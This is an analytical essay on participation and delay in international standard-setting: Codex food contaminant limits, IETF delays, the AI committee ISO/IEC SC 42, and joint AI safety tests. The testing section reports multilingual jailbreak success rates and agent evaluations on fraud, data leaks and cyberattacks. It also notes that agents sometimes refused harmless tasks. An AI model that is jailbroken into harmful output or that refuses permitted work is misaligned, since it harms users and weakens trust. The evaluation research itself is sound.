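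In June 2025 the working group proposed 10 micrograms, the same figure as in 2018. According to INC's *Committee discontinues work towards ML for total aflatoxins in ready-to-eat peanuts*, the association opposed the limit because of gaps in the data, and the committee acknowledged that collection errors had left the data incomplete. An international union of food scientists also complained that the group's report had arrived late (IUFoST, 2025). The committee stopped work on the limit. Leprêtre reports that it wanted to give growers time to apply a revised code of practice, and governments time to submit better measurements, before anyone proposed a limit again.

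The Commission adopted the revised code in November 2025, with a new section on how roasting reduces aflatoxins (Codex Alimentarius, 2025). The peanut limit was not on the agenda for the committee's next session, in Cairo in October 2026 (U.S. Codex Office, *Codex Alimentarius Commission*, 2026). Peanut exporters still have no Codex limit to cite against the EU's limit of 4 micrograms. Wieck and Grant found that the share of African peanut exports going to the EU has fallen sharply since it set that limit in 2010, while Latin America has kept its position in the EU market.

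The same committee handled a similar complaint about lead in spices differently. In 2024 India wanted to drop several of the proposed limits because the data did not represent enough regions. Brazil, which led the drafting, replied that members had already had three calls for data and could reopen a limit if new measurements arrived. The committee sent eight limits for final adoption that year, although the EU, Egypt, Indonesia and Türkiye thought some of them too high.

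It finished the last two limits, for cinnamon and other bark spices and for dried herbs, in 2025. Both were lower than the working group had proposed. Leprêtre reports that the Commission adopted them that November, with reservations from Egypt, India and Russia on both and from China on bark spices. India had wanted a looser limit for bark spices, while Egypt had earlier supported a stricter one.

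A committee can therefore set a standard with limited data if it is willing to go ahead over objections. The peanut data had a more serious problem, because the committee could not tell which measurements came from the product it was regulating.

### Company interests and Internet standards

The most careful measurement of what slows a standards committee comes from a body outside food and medicine, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the technical rules that let computers exchange data over the Internet. Its participants are individuals rather than countries. Anyone can submit a draft, and a working group must reach "rough consensus", which means support from well over half of the active participants, as judged by the group's chair.

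In *Standard Setting Committees* (2010), the economist Timothy Simcoe studied 2,601 drafts that 249 IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003. He measured delay as the number of days between a draft's first version and its last revision. The standards took 774 days on average.

Comparing early and late standards would not show why they slowed down, since the technology also became more complicated. To get around this, Simcoe compared the IETF's standards with documents its working groups publish to describe an idea or an experiment without endorsing it. Both go through the same review, so an overloaded reviewer or a slow chair should delay both. But companies have little reason to fight over a document that nobody has to follow. If commercial conflict causes delay, it should therefore delay standards more than the other documents.

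Simcoe measured commercial interest by the share of organisations on each group's mailing list that had company addresses, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Each extra percentage point lengthened the time to agree on a standard by 7.8 days, relative to the other documents. The share rose by about 30 points over the period, which adds up to a delay of 234 days, or nearly eight months. His other estimates, including some that compare documents within the same group, range from 5.4 to 12.3 days a point, or about five months to a year in total. The effect was larger for standards close to the applications people use, where companies were introducing competing products.

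The IETF was also growing fast. Its first meeting in 1986 drew 21 people, and by 2001 more than 2,000 regularly attended, according to Simcoe's earlier chapter, *Delay and de jure standardization* (2006). The later study does not separately estimate the effect of the number of participants, so it does not rule one out. The time to agree on a standard rose by 49 days a year and the time for the other documents rose by 31, so conflict over standards can explain only the 18-day difference. Some of the increase common to both could come from having more people and more drafts.

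In Simcoe's bargaining model, members hold out in the hope that the committee will choose their own technology. Each member of a bigger committee has a smaller chance of that, and so has less to gain by waiting. Committee size might therefore matter less than one would expect, though the overall effect of adding members is ambiguous in the model.

His results for academic and non-profit authors may be more relevant to poorer countries. Their standards took three to six months longer than those of company authors, again relative to the other documents. Simcoe attributes this to their having less to bargain with. A large company can license a patent cheaply or support a rival on another standard in return for agreement, but a university researcher who works on one standard cannot. A country that sends one delegate to one committee is probably in a similar position.

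### Comment periods and calendars

Some delay comes from the procedure and would occur even with few members. In March 2012 the Codex contaminants committee asked JECFA to assess cadmium in cocoa. JECFA's next meeting, that June, was too soon, so it took up the request in June 2013. The committee had already held its 2013 session in April, so it did not discuss the assessment until March 2014, two years after requesting it.

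Codex has two rounds of written comments largely because most of its members cannot attend every meeting, so including them is one reason for the delay these rounds cause. But a comment period has a fixed length however many governments reply, though more replies make more work for whoever has to sort them.

Skipping steps and working online between sessions both save time. Cutting the time for comments is riskier, because it would hurt newcomers most. The peanut group's invitation, Codex Alimentarius' *Maximum level for total aflatoxins in ready-to-eat peanuts*, provided for two rounds of comments but listed English as the only working language. Officials who have to translate a draft before they can consult anyone already complain that documents reach them too late.

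More money for scientific advice would shorten the wait without that drawback. Leprêtre reports that, because of WHO's budget cuts, JECFA could assess only arsenic at its October 2025 meeting and put off dioxins. A meeting on veterinary drug residues was also postponed. A larger membership may mean more requests to the experts, but it did not cause the cuts.

### Missing measurements

Bringing in countries from new regions often exposes an existing lack of data, as it did with spices. A narrower group could have set a limit sooner only by ignoring that gap, and might have had to start again later, as ICH did with its 2003 storage test for hot climates. ICH produced the first version of that standard quickly, but the replacement did not come until 2026.

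The peanut case suggests that a committee should define the product and the data format before it asks for measurements. The contaminants committee seems to have learned this, since in 2025 it finished general guidance on how members should collect and analyse data. Funding laboratories also helps, though the effect takes years. If the data is still poor, a committee can set a limit and commit to reviewing it, much as Brazil proposed for lead.

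### Disagreement and blocking

When new members grow, sell or eat different things from the old ones, real disagreements slow the committee down. The clearest case is cadmium, where Latin American and African cocoa producers were on opposite sides. But long disputes don't require broad participation. The dispute over growth hormones was mainly between the United States and the EU, and Europe's standards for its AI Act are late although no low-income country sits on the committees that draft them. The standard for dates took ten years without a dispute with a powerful member.

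Splitting a product into categories, as the cocoa group did, lets a committee finish the easy parts first. Majority voting also helps. Thomas Sommerer and three co-authors (2021) found that the output of decisions at 30 international organisations grew faster where governments could decide by majority. Giving companies and campaign groups access was also associated with more output, but only where majority voting was more common. The study measured the number of decisions, not their quality, and it examined access for private groups, so it offers little direct evidence about adding countries. It does suggest that a body can open up without slowing down if its members can decide by majority.

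Some members also delay standards because the delay benefits them, and to outsiders this can look the same as real disagreement. Wieck and Grant say the EU adopted its cadmium limits in 2015. Since then, African chocolate producers have sold about four times as much to the EU as Latin American producers. African governments may sincerely have thought the Codex limit too lax in 2019, but the delay that followed their objection may also have protected their producers' lead in the EU.

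Under consensus, each new member could block a text, but the longest blockages at Codex have come from established members defending national laws. A Codex working group that examined stalled standards in 2012 listed national bans, fear of a WTO challenge and consumer opinion among the causes. The limits for bovine somatotropin, a hormone used to increase cows' milk production, have been stuck at the last step of the Codex procedure since 1998. Such cases are rare. Between 2010 and 2019 the Commission adopted 328 texts and sent 14 back for more discussion, according to Wieck and Grant's yearly figures. It also agreed to drop 32 pieces of work, including a standard for processed cheese after more than ten years.

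*Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) models consensus as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the others to give up. Waiting can help the better proposal win, because its backers have more reason to hold out. But the harm from delay can outweigh this benefit, and under the model a neutral party with the power to break a deadlock may help. A strict deadline is a less reliable remedy. ISO's rule that a project lapses after 36 months puts pressure on members that want a standard, but members that want none only have to wait for the project to lapse.

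### What members think of the pace

In 2023, 131 members replied to Codex's annual survey on how useful its texts are. They were less satisfied with the texts' timeliness than with their authority and credibility (Whitworth, 2024, *Codex survey reveals feedback from members*). According to the survey's findings, there is a trade-off, since the consultation and scientific review that take up the time are a large part of why governments trust the texts.

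In the 2024 survey, which 134 members answered, respondents from high-income countries were less satisfied with timeliness than those from poorer countries, Food Safety News reports. High-income countries also depend on Codex less. In 2023, about 80 per cent of low- and middle-income respondents said they used its texts a great deal or quite a bit as a baseline for their own rules, while more than 70 per cent of high-income respondents used them only somewhat or very little.

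A government that relies heavily on Codex texts because it cannot assess risks itself may prefer a text it can copy with confidence to an earlier one, though the surveys did not measure how much delay members would accept for a more credible text. When asked in 2024 what keeps countries from applying Codex texts, members named the time taken to develop them as one barrier, along with their technical complexity, their voluntary status and a shortage of money and trained staff at home.

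## The international committee on AI standards

ISO and the IEC write their AI standards in a shared committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. It is an ordinary committee of national delegations, like the one behind ISO 14001, without the special seats ISO created for ISO 26000. The two organisations' joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, proposed SC 42 in 2017, and SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). An American, Wael Diab, has chaired it from the start, and the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat. At the first meeting, members added societal concerns to the programme after ISO's technical board had commented on the plans.

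### Members and officers

| Date | Participating members | Observing members | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 31 | 16 | 47 |
| October 2023 | 37 | 23 | 60 |
| September 2025 | 49 | 26 | 75 |

The 2020 count is from ISO, and the latest is from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). *SC 42 Summary of Plenary Outcomes* (Diab, 2024) put developing countries at a third of the members in 2023, and the share was about the same in 2025. Their number therefore rose from about 20 to about 25, while the number of other members rose from about 40 to about 50. Developing countries make up more than three-quarters of ISO's whole membership, so they are heavily underrepresented on this committee.

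ISO's president, Sung Hwan Cho, cited the one-third share at a 2025 panel as part of an effort to leave no one behind, according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025). But the figure doesn't distinguish countries like Brazil from low-income ones. Egypt, Brazil and India are members, and China, the Philippines and Türkiye also took part in the October 2024 plenary. Attendance at plenaries of the parent committee, JTC 1, gives some idea of who is missing. Brazil, China, India, Nigeria and South Africa attended as members in May 2026, but no low-income country did (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). Zimbabwe had attended six months earlier, with Tanzania as an observer (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2025).

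About 250 people attend a typical SC 42 plenary, half of them online, and more than 800 experts work on its projects. Attendance may depend on the host. Construction World's *India Hosts ISO-IEC Meet, Pushes for Global AI Standards Leadership* reports over 350 experts from 70 countries in New Delhi in 2025, while Standards Australia (2025) expected more than 180 in Sydney that October. The New Delhi figure is hard to reconcile with the committee's own estimate for the same year and may include guests at the opening.

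The people who run the working groups come almost entirely from rich countries. In September 2025 the committee and its partner committees had filled 15 convenor posts, one with an expert from China and one with an expert from South Africa. ISO's committee on language and terminology, not SC 42, appointed the South African, who co-convenes the group on language processing. Experts from Ireland held three posts, more than those from Africa, Latin America and Asia outside Japan combined.

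The pattern is similar among project editors, who prepare the drafts. In October 2020 SC 42 reappointed editors for 11 documents, including one editor from India and one from China. Four years later it reappointed editors or co-editors for 27 documents, including two people from India and two from China. The share from developing countries hardly changed, and none came from any developing country other than these two.

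### What the standards require

The committee's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems. Members set up an advisory group on the idea in October 2019, approved the project a year later and published the standard in December 2023. Like ISO 14001, it is designed so that organisations can be certified against it. Organisations that develop or use AI must assess risks and their AI systems' potential effects on individuals and society, and keep records. An annex lists 38 controls, and an organisation must explain any it leaves out.

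ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate and bans no type of system. Two companies could sell medical chatbots, one of which gives wrong advice twice as often as the other, and both could be certified if they had assessed the risk, chosen controls and kept the records. The strictness of such a standard depends on what it requires companies to document, test or disclose.

Suppose the chatbots are sold in Nigeria. A standard might require the company to document the languages its patients use. A stricter version would require it to test the chatbot in each of those languages, and the strictest would also require it to publish the results. None of these versions sets a numerical limit, but the second could cost the company far more than the first. Replacing "shall" with "should" would turn any of these requirements into a recommendation.

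Two other documents support the certificates. ISO/IEC 42005, from May 2025, gives guidance on assessing an AI system's impact. ISO/IEC 42006, from July 2025, sets requirements for the firms that audit and certify others, including specialist knowledge of AI. That requirement makes certificates more credible but may leave poorer countries with few certifiers at first. Some firms in developing countries had the same trouble with earlier management standards. The editors of both documents were German.

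The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers the testing of AI systems. SC 42 created it in October 2024 with two parts, an overview of testing and a guide to verification and validation (Part 3). Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need. Part 3 covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof, as well as simulation and evaluation frameworks. Both parts had reached the publication stage by late 2025, according to MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Work continues on a part about what makes a good benchmark and how to test generative AI, including red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

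This series could eventually include test conditions close to those in food and medicine standards. So far it mainly describes existing test methods and how to organise them.

### Projects from India and China

New participants at Codex found it easier to add a text than to change one that existing members cared about. The AI committee's public records suggest the same pattern. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) name the countries that objected to each decision or abstained. At that meeting, in Versailles, members sent six proposals for new projects to a ballot.

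| Proposed project | Editor's country | Objected | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing machine-learning models | China | UK, US | Australia, Austria, Brazil, France, Luxembourg, South Korea, Sweden |
| Removing personal identities from training data | India | US | Brazil |
| Assessing the reliability of AI systems | India | Australia, UK, US | Brazil, Germany, Luxembourg |
| Quality of the data that generative AI produces | India | Australia, Germany, UK, US | Austria, Brazil, Luxembourg, Switzerland |
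| Template for documenting ethical implications | South Korea | Germany, UK | Australia, Brazil |
| Framework for teams of people and machines | Japan | None | Brazil |

The United States objected to all four proposals with Indian or Chinese editors and to neither of the other two. That could reflect rivalry, but six proposals is a small sample, and the record doesn't include the reasons for the objections. The objectors may have thought the committee had too much work. The committee had named balancing new and existing projects as a challenge that year, and the United Kingdom also objected to extending deadlines for existing projects.

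By September 2025 the committee listed model descriptions, the quality of generative AI's output and human-machine teams among its new areas of work, so at least one Indian and one Chinese proposal seem to have passed despite the objections. It also listed guidance on generative AI applications. A year earlier India's national committee on AI had met to discuss its own proposal with nearly the same title, according to *Outcome of 37th Meeting of Artificial Intelligence Sectional committee LITD 30* (2024) from the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS), the national standards body. This is fairly good evidence that India can get a subject onto the agenda.

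Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports that China has led 29 foundational standards and 49 for particular sectors, though the total includes work in other committees, such as those on smart cities. China also developed a proposal with several other countries on generative AI risks, including deepfakes and the deliberate corruption of models. *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (付, 2026) reports an official's statement that EU bodies now use a data quality standard drafted under Chinese leadership as a reference for checking compliance, but it quotes no European official.

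Brazil abstained on all six proposals in Versailles. It may have had no national position on them, or may not have wanted to take sides. Under ISO's rules an abstention still counts as taking part, so Brazil's record would look as good as India's in a table of participation.

### Looking for a changed text

No public record shows that a developing country's proposal changed the wording of an SC 42 standard, though one may have. ISO requires a user account to view the committee's working documents, so outsiders cannot compare successive drafts or see which comments the drafters accepted. Balzarova and Castka could do this for ISO 26000 only because ISO had made that standard's drafting papers public.

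Fort (2024) points out in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that even the finished standards are mostly behind a paywall. ISO and the IEC rely on the income from selling them. In 2023 the committee supported a request to make its standard on AI terminology free.

Part 3 of the testing series comes closest to a documented contribution. It began as a separate project on verification and validation, with Raghavendra Bhat of India as co-editor. Indian experts therefore probably shaped some of the text, but people outside the committee cannot tell how much without the drafts.

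In May 2024, the chair of India's national committee, Pushpak Bhattacharyya, went over the latest international meeting with members and asked them to keep reviewing documents and sending input, according to the committee's minutes (BIS, 2024). India therefore has the kind of national preparation that Büthe and Mattli consider decisive. The minutes do not show what became of the input.

A better-documented change came from MLCommons. In October 2024 SC 42 gave the consortium liaison status, which lets an outside organisation contribute without a vote, and chose five people from Canada, Japan, Luxembourg and the United States as contacts. About a year later, both new parts of the testing series cited MLCommons benchmarks as examples of standardised testing. Companies need not use those benchmarks, but the consortium had a finished product that the drafters could cite, whereas a country that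 objects to a draft often has no alternative ready.

Liaison status is also unevenly spread. In 2026, 28 organisations had it, at least ten of them European, including a trade union confederation and a small-business association. UNESCO and other global bodies also had it, but no regional organisation from Africa, Asia or Latin America did.

### What advocates expect

Okolo and Raji (2026) argue for wider participation in AI rules in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*. They use "Global Majority" for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have suffered social and economic marginalisation. They want these countries to take part in technical standards from the start, rather than be invited after others have written the draft.

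They expect several parts of the standards to change:

- **Connectivity.** Only 27 per cent of people in low-income countries use the Internet. Okolo and Raji want working groups to study how standards can suit places with poor connections, including ways to process and store data with little bandwidth.
- **Languages and local data.** AI systems learn mostly from Western data and often fit other places badly. Okolo and Raji ask for shared resources in several languages, though they do not spell out a testing requirement.
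- **Data protection.** About 38 of Africa's 55 countries have data protection laws with provisions on automated processing. Okolo and Raji want standards to work under different approaches to privacy, and cite concerns that copying European rules can produce a poor fit.

The first expectation has a close parallel in medicine. ICH's original drug storage test was designed for a temperate climate, and countries with humid climates chose a harsher test. An AI test designed for fast connections and English-speaking users has a similar flaw, and experts from countries where those conditions are less common would probably notice it sooner. Outside ISO, several governments and institutes have already tried joint tests in many languages.

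Okolo and Raji propose no standard on the pay and conditions of people who label data to train AI systems, although companies often hire these workers in poorer countries. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy, which they describe, does list unemployment and unequal access to AI among the risks, along with electronic waste, data centres' water use and the loss of indigenous knowledge. An African delegation that followed the strategy would presumably focus more on broadening what AI standards cover than on tightening any one requirement.

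Their evidence is mostly about exclusion, and they give no example of a technical standard that changed because poorer countries took part. Their section on standards bodies covers the OECD, UNESCO and a coalition of civil society groups, which issued principles and guidelines. A set of principles is easier to broaden than a technical standard, because adding a principle doesn't oblige anyone to build a test for it.

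Some of the subjects developing countries raise are already in SC 42's programme. In 2022 the committee began a report on AI's environmental effects, including carbon emissions and waste, two years before the African Union's strategy. An Australian edited the report, and the committee published it in 2025. Since 2023, members have also worked on guidance for "lightweight" AI systems that need few computing resources, which could help where hardware is scarce. Companies in rich countries also want such systems, for phones and cars. A developing country might therefore get a standard it wants without having influenced it.

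### Few experts and many companies

To take part in SC 42's work, a country needs people who can read the drafts. The committee had 61 active projects in September 2025. If a country has two experts and each can follow three projects properly, it has no informed view on the other 55. Okolo and Raji explain that such experts are scarce because many universities in poorer countries lack computing power and specialised teachers, and because researchers often move to richer countries for better pay.

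Delegates who attend online avoid travel costs but still have to find the working time. The committee has surveyed national bodies about overlapping meetings and "call fatigue". The fatigue is probably worse for a small delegation, which has nobody to share the calls with. Codex's first trust fund paid for travel, but many delegates still had little to say, so travel grants alone would probably achieve little in this committee either.

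Fort doubts that a body with such broad membership can write good safety standards for the most advanced AI. Comparing three possible groups of countries, Fort rates a globally inclusive one, modelled on SC 42, high on legitimacy but low on expertise and speed of response. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, and the low score for expertise fits the average member better than the drafters, who come mostly from countries with strong AI industries. SC 42 also wrote ISO/IEC 42001 in just over three years while its membership was growing, which is quick compared with Codex.

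Companies present a different problem, because a multinational can be represented through more than one country. The American mirror committee includes IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia, but also the American arms of Japan's Mitsubishi Electric and Finland's Nokia, according to INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence*. Those two companies could also take part through their home countries' standards bodies. Marta Janczarski convenes SC 42's working group on foundational standards for Ireland. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) lists Janczarski as a national standards officer at Microsoft.

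ISO allows company employees to serve on national delegations, and companies employ many of the people who know how AI systems work. But this practice makes a count of countries overstate the variety of interests represented. Nobody has published a count of company staff in SC 42's delegations like the one that showed Coca-Cola in sixteen delegations to the Codex talks on food labels. If poorer countries fill their new seats with local staff of the same few technology companies, membership will broaden but the standards may hardly change.

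### The Seoul Statement

ISO, the IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, responded to these concerns together on 2 December 2025. They issued the Seoul Statement at a summit in South Korea with more than 300 participants from 65 countries. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) lists four commitments:

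1. Include the social side of AI, as well as the technical side, in standards.
2. Improve understanding of how standards and human rights affect each other.
3. Strengthen an inclusive community of people who develop and apply AI standards.
4. Work with governments and companies to build countries' capacity in AI.

ITU's *Key international organizations align on AI standards* gives the same list. Neither account gives a budget, deadline or participation target, so it would be hard to show that the three organisations had broken the third or fourth commitment. The first two commitments concern what standards cover, and SC 42 had already made a version of the first in Beijing in 2018.

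Some of the practical work began before the statement. In July 2025 the three organisations and their partners launched a free online database of more than 700 AI standards and technical reports, and they planned to add training in 2026. The database helps a small standards body find out which standards exist, but a government still has to buy many of the texts. ISO also runs programmes under its action plan for developing countries, and SC 42 holds free workshops twice a year. The committee credits its outreach with raising the number of member countries by 15 per cent in the year before the summit.

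The organisations have published little about what the training has achieved. They most often cite membership figures, which were already rising before Seoul. More useful measures would be the number of editors from countries that had never supplied one and the number of new members' comments that drafters accepted. SC 42 already names its editors in its resolutions, but outsiders could count the comments only if ISO opened the comment files.

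## AI tests and agreements made by small groups of countries

SC 42 admits any national standards body, and its best-known standard sets no limit on how dangerous an AI model may be. Some researchers would rather start with a small group of countries that could agree faster and on stricter rules. Governments have partly tried this since 2024 through AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced AI models.

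### Three groups for different kinds of standard

In 2024 Fort proposed that the institutes help write standards through three groups of countries, and suggested which standards would suit each.

| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a 2024 statement on AI safety | High | Low | High | How developers manage risk; how to test models, including safety thresholds |
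| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | How developers manage risk, such as plans for responding to incidents |
| All members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Terminology; how AI systems connect to each other |

The signatories are the EU and ten rich countries, including Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. A safety threshold depends on how much risk a society will accept, and Fort expects like-minded countries to agree on that sooner than the whole of SC 42 would. They could then submit the result to SC 42 to make it an international standard. Broad membership is worth the delay for standards that connect systems, because these are of little use unless most countries adopt them. Fort also suggests subjects for the United States and China that could build trust between the two rivals.

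Fort concedes that the Seoul group would look like a project of rich countries and that China might reject its standards. Talks between the United States and China would leave out most of the world. Fort hopes other countries would copy the standards anyway, especially if they became binding in the countries that wrote them. Most of the institutes would also need a wider mandate to write standards.

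Under this plan, countries outside the small groups would help define terms and connections, while a small group would decide how much danger is acceptable. One of Fort's examples also fits the plan badly, because Fort assigns SC 42 shared methods for interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), which requires the kind of expertise that Fort thinks SC 42's members lack.

### Three joint tests

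The body most similar to the Seoul group is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which dropped the words "AI Safety Institutes" from its name in late 2025. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Kenya is the only member that is not a high-income country. The network has published three joint tests.

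| Date | Led by | Models | Languages | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 | General abilities, such as mathematics and reading |
| February 2025 | Singapore | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | 10 | Safeguards against harmful requests |
| July 2025 | Singapore, United Kingdom | Unnamed open and closed models | 9 | AI agents: fraud, leaks of private data, cyberattacks |

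The 2024 pilot was meant to teach the three institutes how to run the same test together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as it was then called, acknowledged that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal differences between models.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second test, which was the first to examine safety in many languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 English prompts into nine other languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Singapore ran the models, a third model judged the answers, and people who knew each language checked that model's judgments.

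The human checkers found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Most languages did slightly worse than English, but all came within about 10 to 15 per cent of it. The gap was wider for jailbreaking, where in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. In Japan's own run, jailbreaks succeeded against one model 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English. On privacy, however, English did worse than the other languages. The results come from two models, mostly from single runs, with few human checkers for each language.

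The third test covered agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the models passed about 40 per cent of the fraud and data-leak tasks in English, slightly more than in other languages overall. The best result in any language was about 57 per cent for one model and 35 per cent for the other. These pass rates were lower than those in the second test, but a pass was also harder to get. An agent failed if it carried out part of a harmful task, but it could also fail by refusing a harmless one or being unable to use the tools, so some failures reflect a lack of ability more than dangerous behaviour.

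These models are all old now, but the language gap remains. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents in English and ten other languages. Every agent did worse outside English, by 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points, and larger models did not have smaller gaps. The study measured whether agents completed ordinary tasks, so it is not direct evidence about safety.

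### Who changed what the institutes tested

Members outside Europe and North America did change the tests, but the most influential member was Singapore, a rich country. It led the multilingual test and the fraud half of the agent test, wrote the guide for human checkers and ran the models on its own software. Japan supplied 48 of the prompts in the second test, and some were clearly Japanese, so testers had to assess, for example, a Telugu answer to a question about the family of a man in Yokohama.

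Kenya's clearest contribution came in the third test. According to *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), Kenya wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, and the tools the agents needed for them. The other 69 came from published benchmarks. This meets the strict definition of influence, because those ten tasks would not have been in the test without Kenya.

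The choice of languages is weaker evidence of influence. The 2024 pilot reported results in Swahili and Yoruba with no documented African role in the analysis (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*). The later tests included Telugu and then Hindi, although India has no institute in the network. Canada analysed Cantonese and Farsi. A rich country with many immigrants can supply speakers of languages from countries outside the network.

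People who speak a language but live in another country may judge answers by the wrong country's rules. Canada's team assessed the Cantonese answers under Canadian law and found that a prompt about copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada. Kenya's team noticed that the judge model had failed to recognise a refusal that began with the Kiswahili for "Sorry, I can't". Anyone fluent in Kiswahili could have caught that error, but the fraud tasks probably needed people who knew which frauds were common in Kenya.

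Adan and colleagues coded what each institute did in all three tests. They distinguish authority over content, such as adding tasks or a language, from authority over the framework, which includes the scoring rules and the definition of harm. Kenya gained authority over content between the second and third tests. The institutes that led each test kept authority over the framework and also ran the models. Four other institutes contributed substantially to the design of the agent test, and Kenya was the only one of the four that ran no models.

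The records don't show whether Kenya wanted to run models but could not. Canada, a rich country, has no record of running any either, so income alone does not explain the division of work. The scoring worked worst where outside control was weakest. In the agent test, the two judge models disagreed with people on about 23 and 28 per cent of tasks, and Adan and colleagues report that the judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a test.

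Adding members did not visibly slow the network. It grew from three participants to nine and still carried out three tests within about ten months. However, Adan and colleagues found no published joint test after July 2025.

### From tests to guidance

A test affects standards only if someone writes its lessons into a text. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites the multilingual test as evidence that safety training can be less effective in languages other than English. Companies that build advanced models therefore know about the findings.

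The network's own guidance seems to owe more to the United States. In 2026 the members completed their first best-practice document, which is for outside organisations that test AI. UK AISI writes that the document builds on existing publications, most notably one by the American standards agency NIST. NIST (2026) had already said that the network's preliminary consensus reflected much of the American institute's work, and that the institute would advocate for American interests in the network. NIST has an incentive to claim credit, but UK AISI's account supports its claim.

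The United States had not taken part in the agent test. Its influence came from having a draft ready, which fits Büthe and Mattli's findings on early information better than any theory based on the number of members. UK AISI lists four topics in the guidance: choosing objectives and benchmarks, making results comparable, getting the best performance out of a model, and running and recording tests. None is specifically about language, although the second test had shown that literal translation was not enough. All four are about how to measure, whereas Fort had hoped that such a group would agree on safety thresholds.

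### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is a more political attempt by a small group. President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting on 9 November 2026, and six countries and ten companies signed at first (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

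The statement remained open to new endorsements, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which also lists four civil society signatories. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries and nine companies. Compared with the Canadian list, it added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitted the Japanese company Sakana AI. Sierra Leone is the only low-income country of the nine countries.

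The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, supported by common technical standards. They agreed to publish their evaluation results in a standard format, except for sensitive findings. Developers promised to build ways of shutting down models under their control, even during training. They also promised to support testing by independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The text sets no deadlines and no risk level at which a developer must stop. The French safety group CeSIA said the agreement lacked teeth.

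According to the club-first theory, a small group of committed countries should be able to agree on strict terms. The Paris group was small, but it included the companies that the terms would bind, and any of them could have refused to sign. A company also has little reason to accept a strict limit while Google and Meta remain free to ignore it. The organisers wanted more signatories, and a firm limit might have deterred some. One declaration cannot refute the theory, but it shows that having few members is not enough to make an agreement strict.

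The published copies differ slightly. The Dutch government's copy and the Élysée's, in its *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian copy does not. Someone may have had the word added late, or one copy may contain a mistake.

The next step may be a somewhat larger group. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that the United Kingdom wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes the United States, China, Brazil, India and South Africa.

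### The United Nations route

Every country can take part in discussions of AI governance through the United Nations. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, under a General Assembly resolution. The South Centre, a research organisation run by developing countries, told the meeting that AI governance would be legitimate only if poorer countries had an equal voice in it.

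South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) makes seven requests, and only one is directly about taking part in setting AI standards, safety approaches and evaluation frameworks. Most of the others concern access to AI and its benefits:

- control over the use of national data to train AI, and a fair share of the benefits
- money for infrastructure, including a proposed Global Fund on AI
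- partnerships to build skills and institutions
- compulsory sharing of knowledge and technology
- support for open-source AI

The remaining request is for compatible rules that each country can adapt to local conditions. This resembles Gilligan's argument that members of one agreement can accept different levels. This flexibility works well for rules on how a hospital uses AI but much less well for limits on dangerous models, because a model that one country tolerates can do harm in another.

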